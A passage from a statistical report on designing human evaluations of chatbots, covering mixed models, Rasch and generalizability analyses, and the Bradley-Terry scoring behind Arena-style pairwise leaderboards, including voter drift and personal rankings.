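Most small studies will also underestimate the variance. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated 90,000 datasets with three, five or ten groups and found that mixed models tended to underestimate the variance between groups. One reason is that a handful of groups usually won't include the extremes. With three AI models, the median estimate is about 30% below the true value, though a few estimates that are far too high bring the average up to it.

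There is no agreed minimum number of groups for a random effect. Ecologists commonly ask for at least five, psychologists for 10 to 20 and sociologists for 30 to 50, according to Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*. They advise starting with random effects whatever the number of groups, and switching to fixed effects only if the fit is singular. But they and Gomes mainly had in mind studies where the researcher is interested in something other than the groups. If the model share is itself the result, eight models are barely enough.

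### Eight particular models or a sample of chatbots

The interval from 0.08 to 0.88 is for how much chatbots in general differ in warmth, assuming these eight are a random sample. If the evaluator only wants to know how much these eight differ from one another, the only uncertainty is in measuring them, and the same ratings give a much narrower interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28.

In the mixed model, this means treating the chatbots as fixed effects:

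```
rating ~ model + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:model)
```

The software then estimates an average for each chatbot instead of a variance for chatbots as a group. One advantage of fixed effects, according to Gomes, is that they prevent people from generalising to groups they haven't studied.

The chatbots in an evaluation are rarely a random sample, so it is usually better to treat them as fixed effects and the people as random effects. The evaluator can still report the model share as a description of these eight chatbots. To support a claim about chatbots in general, the evaluator would need to draw more than eight at random from a defined list.

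### Rating scales with uneven steps

The calculations so far treat the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible if the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. This assumption is less safe when most ratings are at one end of the scale, because two answers that both get a 7 may differ a good deal.

The many-facet Rasch model, which is widely used in educational testing, avoids the assumption. It can be built up in three steps:

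1. Start with a yes-or-no question, such as "Was this answer warm?" The odds of a yes depend on the warmth of the answer minus the severity of the rater. The model measures both in logits, or units of log-odds, where 0 means even odds and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.
2. Subtract the difficulty of the question. "Was it polite?" is easier to satisfy than "Did it make you feel understood?"
3. Replace the yes or no with a series of steps between neighbouring categories, each with its own threshold.

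The result is:

> log(chance of rating k ÷ chance of rating k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5 logits, the question has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 1.0. Ruth is lenient, with a severity of −0.5, so the right-hand side is 1.5 − 0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.0. If she is choosing between a 4 and a 5, she gives the 5 about 73% of the time. Lena has a severity of +0.5, which brings the sum to 0, so she is equally likely to give either. In the model, the gap between them comes from severity, and the answer's quality is the same in both cases.

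Severity is the rater effect with the sign reversed, but this model has no term for the pairing effect, so a rater's special liking for one chatbot ends up in the residuals along with error. The residuals can be large. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the scores that eight human raters gave the SummEval summaries. Even with terms for summary quality, rater severity and question difficulty, the model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Cong and colleagues point out that large residuals may reflect disagreement about a particular summary, a poor fit or structure that the model leaves out.

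Views also differ on what to do when the data fit the model poorly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a strict tradition that requires the data to fit the model and treats misfit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) instead relaxes the model, partly because it may be unrealistic to assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone. For chatbots, that means assuming there are no pairing effects. An evaluator who removes every "misfitting" rater may therefore remove the people with the most distinctive tastes.

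### What correcting for severity changed

Two applications of the Rasch model to AI systems had very different results. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 trained raters. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

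T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After correction for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the models because some models had harsher raters than others.

The design makes this explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their results a proof of concept, also fitted the Rasch model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a joint version. The corrected scores may therefore not be on quite the same scale. The new order could be due to the separate fits, or to the way the model handles scales on which many raters mostly gave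 7s.

In the second study, correction changed almost nothing. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues had two experts judge the same 249 answers from a programming tutor on five yes-or-no criteria. The experts' severities were −0.036 and +0.036 logits, a gap that changes a 50% chance of a "yes" by less than two percentage points. There was little to correct because the experts had trained together, compared notes during the study, and each judged every answer.

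The choice of criterion mattered far more. Both experts said that the tutor gave relevant guidance in about 40% of answers and that its guidance was accurate in nearly 90%. However, the published difficulty estimates need some caution, because identifying the student's mistake comes out as much harder than giving relevant guidance, even though both experts said the tutor did it more often (51% to 53% of answers, compared with 39% to 41%). When the same raters judge every answer on every criterion, a Rasch model should normally keep the order of the raw percentages.

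Correcting for severity is most useful when different raters judge different models, with enough overlap to estimate each rater's severity. In the invented study, all 40 people rate all eight chatbots, so the correction would change the ranking little. If the evaluator is worried about uneven steps in the rating scale, an ordinal mixed model is more useful. It has thresholds like those in the Rasch model but keeps the terms for rater, model and pairing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends checking results against such a model when many ratings are at the top or bottom of a short scale.

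### How dependable the model averages are

The four variances describe single ratings, but evaluators rank chatbots by their averages. Generalizability theory connects the two. Psychologists developed it for educational and psychological tests, and it has two stages. A G study estimates the variances, and a D study (for "decision") uses them to predict how dependable the averages from a planned study would be. The usual measure is the generalizability coefficient:

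> G = model variance ÷ (model variance + error variance of a model's average)

The last term includes everything that could change the ranking if the evaluator repeated the study with new raters. In the full design, each chatbot's score averages the pairing effects over 40 people and the error over 80 conversations. Its error variance is therefore 0.30 ÷ 40 + 0.60 ÷ 80 = 0.015, so G = 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.015) = 0.93. If the evaluator repeated the study with 40 new people, we would expect the two sets of averages to correlate at about 0.93.

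The error includes the rater variance only if each chatbot has its own raters. The table below compares the full design with two smaller ones.

| Design | Ratings | Error variance of a model's average | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 raters judge all eight models twice | 640 | 0.30 ÷ 40 + 0.60 ÷ 80 = 0.015 | 0.93 |
| 10 raters judge all eight models once | 80 | (0.30 + 0.60) ÷ 10 = 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 10 separate raters per model judge it once | 80 | (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.60) ÷ 10 = 0.14 | 0.59 |

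The two smaller designs have the same number of ratings, but the crossed one is more dependable and needs 10 people instead of 80. To match the full design's 0.93, a nested study would need about 94 raters per chatbot, or roughly 750 in total.

Crossing only helps with comparisons. If the evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot's average warmth is at least 5, it matters whether the raters happened to be generous. The index of dependability, Φ, is the same ratio with the rater variance added to the error. It is 0.88 for the full design and 0.59 for both smaller ones.

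The coefficient also depends on how different the chatbots are. If they differed half as much in warmth, the model variance would fall to 0.05 and G for the full design from 0.93 to 0.77.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a chosen value of G when everyone judges every model once:

> raters = G ÷ (1 − G) × (pairing variance + error variance) ÷ model variance

For a G of 0.90, this is 9 × 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 41 people after rounding up. For the chatbots that are more similar in quality, it is 162. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which ranks systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, found that rankings became stable with about 100 to 200 raters. It used pairwise votes and a different test of stability, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

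Adding raters doesn't make up for having few prompts. Suppose 0.05 of the 0.60 error variance comes from chatbots handling some prompts better than others. With a large pool of prompts, this part averages out over the 80 conversations with each chatbot. If everyone used the same two prompts, it would average out over only two, and G would fall from 0.93 to 0.84.

A high coefficient doesn't show that the ratings measure the right thing. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the language models' ratings had a high G and agreed well with those of trained human raters. But each additional standard deviation of text length raised the models' scores by about a quarter of a point more than it raised the humans' scores. Similarly, if all 40 people mistake long answers for warm ones, the chatbots that write the most will rank as the warmest every time.

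### How small a difference the study can detect

A study can have a high G and still be unable to separate two particular chatbots. In the full design, the difference between two chatbots' averages has a standard error of √(2 × 0.015) = 0.17 points. By the usual formula, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about half a point. The eight chatbots are spread widely enough for many pairs to differ by that much, but neighbours in the ranking will often be closer.

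To have the same chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two chatbots, the evaluator would need about 350 people to talk to each of them once. Few evaluations are that large. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many comparisons of generative models would need far more judgments than researchers typically collect. It argues that results shouldn't count as reliable evidence for or against an improvement unless the evaluator has shown, with a pilot study or a power calculation, that the study could have detected one.

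### How dependable one person's pairing effect is

Matching chatbots to people requires a different calculation, because each person's pairing effects have to be measured separately. For one person and one chatbot, the reliability is:

> pairing variance ÷ (pairing variance + error variance ÷ number of conversations)

With two conversations, this is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50. With ten, it is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.06) = 0.83. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula. If Lena rates Alder one point higher than the rater and model effects predict, averaged over two conversations, the best guess is that half a point of this is real. If the average were over ten conversations, it would be 0.83 points.

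Ranking chatbots and matching them to people therefore call for different studies. The table below gives three ways to use the same 640 conversations.

| Raters | Conversations per pair | G for the model averages | Reliability of one person's pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For ranking, the best design uses as many people as possible and no repeats, although the evaluator then cannot calculate the 0.33. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* reports a similar result for language models as raters. Asking the same model to rate each text five times instead of once, with the same instructions, raised G only from 0.74 to 0.78. Using four ratings from two models, each given two sets of instructions, raised it to 0.88.

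For matching, the best design has many conversations with each person. Eight people are too few to learn much about how tastes vary in the population, but each would get good advice about which chatbot to use.

A reliability of 0.50 can still be useful. If the effects follow a normal distribution and the evaluator knows the chatbots' true averages, giving everyone the chatbot with the highest average would raise ratings by about 0.64 points compared with choosing at random. Choosing for each person with perfect knowledge of their pairing effects would add another 0.37 points. Two conversations with each chatbot would be enough to gain 0.21 of those 0.37 points, and eight more would raise the gain only to 0.32.

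### What the study costs

At 15 minutes per conversation, 640 conversations take 160 hours. If the raters earn £9 an hour, their pay comes to £1,440, or £2.25 per conversation. This doesn't include recruitment, platform fees or the evaluator's own time.

The burden on the raters may be a bigger problem than the cost. Each person has 16 conversations, which take four hours and pay £36. Tired raters may answer carelessly, which increases the error variance. Some will drop out, and if those who dislike chatbots leave first, the remaining ratings will be too generous. In the matching study with eight raters, each person would need 20 hours.

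There are two main ways to reduce the burden:

- **Give each person fewer chatbots.** If 80 people each judge four of the eight chatbots twice, in overlapping sets, the study still has 640 conversations and costs £1,440, but each person spends only two hours. With well-balanced sets, G falls only slightly, from 0.93 to about 0.92.
- **Repeat only some of the judgments.** If all 40 people judge each chatbot once and a random eight of them do so again, the study has 384 conversations and costs £864. G falls to about 0.90. The interval for the pairing variance becomes more than twice as wide, so this is a poor economy if pairing effects are the main interest.

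All of these calculations require the variances in advance, and nobody has published a pairing variance for AI systems that an evaluator could use. A pilot study with ten raters, eight chatbots and two conversations per pair would cost £360. If the true pairing variance is 0.30, the pilot would still leave it uncertain, between about 0.07 and 0.53. The evaluator should therefore check that the main study would still be large enough if the true variances were less favourable than the pilot's estimates.

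## Leaderboards built from pairwise votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, runs the best-known public ranking of AI models, which is based on votes between pairs of answers rather than a rating scale. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and votes on models whose names are visible don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and is now a company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

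Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose votes because it is hard to get many different people to grade answers by the same standard. Votes remove this rater effect, but they make the pairing effect much harder to see.

### From votes to scores

A model's win rate depends on its opponents, so Arena doesn't rank models by how often they win. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score:

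> chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The log-odds of a win therefore equal the difference between the two scores, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If Alder beats Birch in 60% of votes (odds of 1.5 to 1) and Birch beats Cedar with odds of 2 to 1, Alder should beat Cedar with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. This lets the leaderboard rank models that voters have rarely or never compared directly.

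Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model would not change the predictions. On the usual Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-scored model wins.

The gaps at the top are far smaller than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings, gives the top two models 1527 and 1520 points for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. With those scores, the leader would win about 51% of votes against the runner-up. It would win about 53% against the model in seventh place, which had 1503 points.

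Arena lists a model once its score has settled, after at least 1,000 votes and usually more. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents and no ties, the margin of error is about 22 points either way, nearly the gap between first and seventh place. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow.

### What subtraction removes

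Suppose Lena votes for whichever chatbot she would have rated higher. Her vote then depends on the difference between two ratings, and each rating follows the equation from the start of this report. Subtracting one from the other gives:

> rating of Alder − rating of Birch = (Alder's model effect − Birch's model effect) + (Lena's pairing effect with Alder − her pairing effect with Birch) + (difference in error)

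In symbols, yᵢ₁ − yᵢ₂ = (m₁ − m₂) + (pᵢ₁ − pᵢ₂) + (eᵢ₁ − eᵢ₂). The mean and the rater effect are the same in both ratings, so they cancel. The nine invented ratings from the first example show the result, with pairing effect and error combined as before:

| | Alder minus Birch | Due to model effects | Due to pairing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Omar | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Lena | +3 | +1 | +2 |
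| Average | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Ruth is generous and Lena is harsh, but this doesn't affect the middle column. The pairing effects vary by person and average to zero, which leaves Alder's one-point lead.

Each vote on Arena is a small crossed study, in which one person judges two models on the same prompt. Anything that affects both answers equally cancels, such as a generous rater, a hard question or a bad mood. This is a large gain for a website that can't control who visits, because it can combine votes from thousands of strangers even if some models were judged by more generous raters. If the model Alder is especially good at spreadsheets, however, that advantage remains in every vote about a spreadsheet.

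### What averaging hides

Pairing effects average out only over the people who vote. If Arena's visitors like technical answers more than other people do, that shared preference becomes part of the model effects, and more votes from similar visitors won't remove it.

A leaderboard score also can't show whether voters disagree about which model is better. If Alder beats Birch in 60% of votes, six voters in ten may always prefer Alder and the other four Birch, or every voter may slightly prefer Alder and choose it 60% of the time. The two cases produce the same data if each person votes only once.

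*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F. In one population, 60% of people rank them from A down to F and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, ten groups of equal size have different rankings, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C, and everyone puts F fourth. In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%, so a Bradley-Terry leaderboard ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F in both cases.

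Trying only the top three models on that leaderboard works well for people in the second population. In the first population, 40% of people who do this will try the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. It is impossible to tell from the pairwise results which population is voting.

They do show that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. If each model beat its neighbour by 60% to 40% and the odds multiplied along the chain, A would beat F about 88% of the time instead of 60%. A poor fit can therefore be a sign of differing tastes, but it doesn't prove that tastes differ, because the fit is equally poor in both populations.

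Haghtalab and colleagues also tested how well Arena's rankings might represent minorities. By their criterion, the top k models fail if more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to all of them. In a simulation with 20 models, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five when users' tastes were tightly clustered, and only for the top five when tastes were more spread out. It passed when tastes were very diverse. The simulated users were based on rankings for 20 categories of prompt, so the failures show how differences between topics could affect the results, but don't measure differences between real people.

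Arena's data contain few chances to measure those. A public log of about 1.8 million votes on 129 models has roughly 490,000 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes each. Hardly anyone judges the same two models again later.

### Adding terms for groups of voters

A Bradley-Terry model can include more than one term per competitor. Arena adds terms for the length and formatting of answers, so that a model gets less credit for a style that voters like. When it first added them, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. These terms describe a preference for style that voters share, so they don't capture pairing effects, which require a term that depends on both the voter and the model.

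HUMAINE, the framework that Petrova and colleagues developed at the research platform Prolific, includes terms of this kind. Its 23,404 participants belonged to 22 demographic groups in the US and UK and compared 28 models. The statistical model gives every AI model a general skill and then adjusts it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics:

> advantage of A over B = (skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B) ÷ √3
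>
> group adjustment = age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment

Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The advantage then determines the chances of the three possible answers, with a number t for how readily people call a tie:

> A wins : tie : B wins = e^advantage : t : e^−advantage

Suppose Alder's skill is 0.2 higher than Birch's, and t is 0.22, so evenly matched models tie about 10% of the time. Alder's age adjustments are +0.2 for people under 35, 0 for those aged 35 to 54 and −0.2 for those 55 and over. Birch's are the reverse, and all other adjustments are zero.

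| Rater's age | Advantage of Alder | Alder wins | Tie | Birch wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.43 | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| 35–54 | 0.20 | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| 55 and over | −0.03 | 44% | 10% | 46% |

An ordinary leaderboard would put Alder first and leave out that the oldest group slightly prefers Birch.

With 22 groups and 28 models, the analysis has to estimate hundreds of adjustments, many from little data. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. A win rate based on 150 comparisons has a standard error of about four percentage points, so some groups will appear to have unusual preferences purely by chance.

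Partial pooling reduces this problem. It uses all the data to estimate the typical size of a set of adjustments, such as those for age, and then pulls each adjustment towards zero, pulling harder on the more uncertain ones. If typical adjustments are about 0.1 and one group's votes give an estimate of +0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, the best guess is +0.1. With a standard error of 0.2, it is only +0.04. Lena's one-point liking for Alder counted as only half a point for the same reason.

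Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's gemini-2.5-pro did better with older people and had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall.

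Rank shifts are an awkward measure because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in score can move one of them several places. Petrova and colleagues don't report how large the shifts would be if the groups had identical tastes. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone shouldn't make the shifts for age about twice as large as the others. The finding about age therefore seems fairly solid, while the shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places could be due more to chance.

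The high tie rate for trust, ethics and safety (65%, against 10% overall) also limits what the votes can show, because a pairing effect for trust can hardly appear if most people see no difference between the models. Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie, and subtraction doesn't remove this rater effect. People under 35 called a tie in 9.7% of overall comparisons and people aged 55 and over did so in 12.5%, but the equation has one value of t per question for everyone.

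HUMAINE adjusts for differences between groups, not between individuals. If Lena is 30 and likes a chatbot that most people her age dislike, her taste stays in the residual, along with error. The 119,890 judgments cover five questions, so they amount to about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per participant, which is too few to estimate anyone's individual pairing effects. Most differences in taste may also be between people in the same group. In the safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analysed, demographic characteristics added almost nothing once the analysis included individual raters and conversations.

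Participants also chose their own topics, so the age effect may reflect differences in topic as well as taste, as in the PRISM dataset. For example, about 13% of conversations were about health, which older people may ask about more often. This matters little when choosing a chatbot for older users, who will presumably ask about the same topics as the older participants, but it makes the shifts weak evidence that age groups would judge the same answer differently.

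HUMAINE weights the groups by their share of the census population, so its overall scores reflect the preferences of adults in the US and UK, while Arena's reflect those of whoever visited the website. This improvement needs no pairing terms.

### Rising standards

Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", reintroduces the rater effect. A voter who presses it is comparing the answers with their own standard, so someone with high standards will press it more often whichever models appear. Standards can also rise over time, and then unchanged models will get worse verdicts.

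*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for such a change in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and compared each pair with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

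The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter, so the arrival of harsher voters does not appear to explain the whole increase. The share also rose by 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, though this figure rests on only 11,642 votes, fewer than 1% of the total. Newcomers were harsher too, and for each month later that people arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

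Harder prompts are a more serious rival explanation because the log doesn't include their text. Chen and colleagues controlled for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, which lowered the trend only to 1.63 points. Among easy English prompts, it was 1.30. Prompts may still have become harder in ways these measures miss, but to explain the trend, those changes would have to account for most of the rise. Voters are identified only by network address, so some apparent changes in one person may come from a different person using the same address. The votes also can't show whether people raised their standards or became better at spotting flaws.

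Relative judgments were much more stable. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change over the period. The share had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes and few models, so the evidence for stability comes mainly from the end of 2023 onwards.

The subtraction predicts this pattern. If Lena becomes one point harsher towards everything, her ratings of Alder and Birch both fall by a point and her preference stays the same. Over the same months, the models on Arena improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, at 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so voters had become harder to please about as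 fast as the models had improved.

Rising standards can still affect scores if "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side, as it does in the ratings Chen and colleagues calculated. For example, suppose a stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about as much as they fell in 2024, its overall score drops from 62% to 59%. Its Elo lead over the other model shrinks from about 83 points to 66, even though it still wins two-thirds of decisive votes. The order of the models stays the same.

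### Anchor models

An anchor model is a version that never changes and stays in the evaluation, so any change in how people judge it must come from something other than the model. Suppose that between January and June, "both are bad" votes rise from 15% to 23% for pairs of anchor models, and from 14% to 18% for pairs that include a chatbot whose developer keeps updating it. The chatbot has probably improved by 4 points, because the change in voters' standards alone would have raised the second figure by 8 points, and it rose by only 4.

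Arena happened to have many such models, so Chen and colleagues could test the correction. They took 18 fixed models with many votes and estimated the monthly drift for each one using only pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After subtracting the drift in the other pairs, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, with three models showing a significant upward trend and one a downward trend.

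The correction assumes that standards rise equally for all models, which is roughly true here but can't be true everywhere. Rising standards would add fewer complaints about a chatbot whose answers are nearly always acceptable than about one in the middle of the range. Anchor models also answer new prompts every month, so harder prompts would look like higher standards. Showing people the same saved prompts and answers each month would avoid this but make the test less realistic.

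Relative scores also need anchors. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a score from 2024 and one from 2026 are comparable only if enough models were evaluated in both periods, or if an overlapping chain of models links them. Retiring old models to make room for new ones removes those links.

### When similar models meet

With Bradley-Terry scores, the same gap in scores implies the same odds of winning for every pair of models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that this fails for closely related models. Judging from both models' results against other opponents, Meta's Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, a smaller version of the same model. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them.

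Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect by multiplying the score gap by a number k, which is 1 for unrelated models:

> log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

| Relation between the models | k, votes from 2023–24 | 95% interval | k, votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same company, different generations | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

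A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. The 2025 data have a thirteenth as many votes as the 2023–24 data, so the differences between the two columns aren't meaningful. The handling of ties matters more. Related models also tie more often, and counting ties as half wins instead of dropping them lowers the 2023–24 figures to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

Correcting for this hardly changes the leaderboard. The average model moves by 2.2 Elo points and none moves by more than 8, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new version's win rate to within 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

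The rating equation suggests one explanation. When Lena compares unrelated chatbots, she has a separate pairing effect with each, and the difference between these effects can outweigh the difference in quality. Two versions of Alder probably have the same manner, so she likes or dislikes both to a similar degree. Her pairing effects then largely cancel, and more of her votes depend on quality.

In the invented study of eight chatbots, the pairing variance is 0.30 and the error variance is 0.60, so together they give the difference between two unrelated chatbots' ratings a variance of 1.80. If the pairing effects cancel completely, this variance falls to 1.20. The same gap in quality is then √(1.80 ÷ 1.20), or about 1.22, times as large relative to the standard deviation of the difference. Differences in taste between voters could therefore produce an effect of about the observed size.

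But the same thing could happen if all voters had identical tastes. Two versions of a model tend to do well and badly on the same prompts and to phrase their answers alike, which leaves few differences to compare. In that case it is the errors that cancel. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs with more similar wording had more decisive votes, by a factor of 1.12 per standard deviation in the 2025 data. This doesn't settle the question, because people also have lasting tastes in wording.

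Arena's data can't separate the two explanations because most votes involve a new prompt, and few voters return often enough to show a stable preference. Separating them would require several people to judge the same pair of answers, and the same people to judge many pairs.

### Uneven sampling and private testing

If one score per model can't fit the votes exactly, the scores depend on which models are compared with each other. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that different rules for choosing pairs can then produce different rankings, even with unlimited votes and unchanged preferences.

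Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena selected models for its pairs very unevenly. The maximum daily sampling rate reached 34% for models from Google or OpenAI, about ten times the maximum for models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

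Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. If the site shows one pair of models twice as often as another, each vote on that pair counts half as much. This corrects for uneven sampling rates among models that are on the site together. It can't supply votes between models that were never there at the same time, and it doesn't correct for who votes or what they ask.

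Private testing can also inflate scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested in the month before it launched Llama 4, and a developer could choose which results to make public. If 27 equally good variants each get 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring one will be rated about 22 points too high on average, three times the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

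Arena still allows developers to test several variants, but it now marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. If the final score uses only the new votes, this removes the advantage due to luck, but not the advantage of choosing, or training, the variant that Arena's voters like best. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Such a model's high score can accurately measure the model effect for Arena's voters but poorly predict what other people will think of the model.

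## Telling differences in taste from noise

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry leaderboard treats differences in taste between voters as noise around one shared ranking. An evaluator who instead ranks the models separately for each voter, from a few dozen votes each, can mistake noise for differences in taste, because the rankings will differ a great deal even if the voters have identical tastes.

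Two 2026 studies of Arena votes conclude that people's tastes differ enough for different models to suit different people. They may be right, but neither shows that a person's taste stays the same from one vote to the next.

### Personal rankings of 115 voters

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used 33,000 votes from Arena's first months, April to June 2023. LMSYS (2023), the research group that then ran the site, released these votes with an anonymous code for each voter. Most people had voted only once or twice, so Gârbacea and colleagues kept only the 115 people, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. These 115 had entered an average of 59 different prompts each.

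For each of the 115 people, they scored 20 models from that person's votes alone, once with Bradley-Terry and once with Elo. In Elo, every model starts at 1000 points, and each vote moves up to 32 points from the loser to the winner, with more for an unexpected win. They compared each personal ranking with the ranking from everybody's votes by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

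The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using Bradley-Terry ratings. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single global leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection".

The paper gives a 95% interval for each average, 0.39 to 0.48 for Elo and −0.01 to 0.10 for Bradley-Terry, and tests whether the correlations differ from zero. These checks show how precisely the averages are known, but not how high they would have been if all 115 people had agreed completely. Estimating that would require a check for noise within each user's votes, such as splitting them in half and comparing the two rankings, and the paper has no such check.

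### What perfect agreement would look like

Each vote compares two models, so with 59 votes per user, each of the 20 models appears about six times per user. A win rate from so few votes has a standard error of about √(0.25 ÷ 5.9) = 0.21. Even if Lena likes a model exactly as much as she likes its opponents, it has about a one-in-five chance of winning at least five or at most one of its six votes.

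The following calculation is only an illustration. It uses win rates instead of Elo or Bradley-Terry scores because they are easier to follow. The expected correlation between one person's win rates and everybody's is:

> shared spread ÷ √(shared spread² + private spread² + standard error²)

The shared spread is the standard deviation of the models' true average win rates. The private spread is how far one person's true win rates typically differ from those averages. If the shared spread is 0.12 and everyone has the same tastes, so the private spread is zero, the correlation is 0.12 ÷ √(0.12² + 0.21²), or about 0.50.

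The actual spread in 2023 was probably a little larger. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) covers nearly the same period and lists Elo ratings for 20 models, from 826 for LLaMA-13B to 1227 for GPT-4. With those ratings, the models' average win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The table shows what this implies under different assumptions.

| Shared spread | Private spread | Votes per user | Expected correlation |
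|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | None | 59 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | None | 59 | 0.56 |
| 0.14 | None | 25 | 0.40 |
| 0.14 | None | 59, a third of them ties | 0.64 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 59 | 0.49 |

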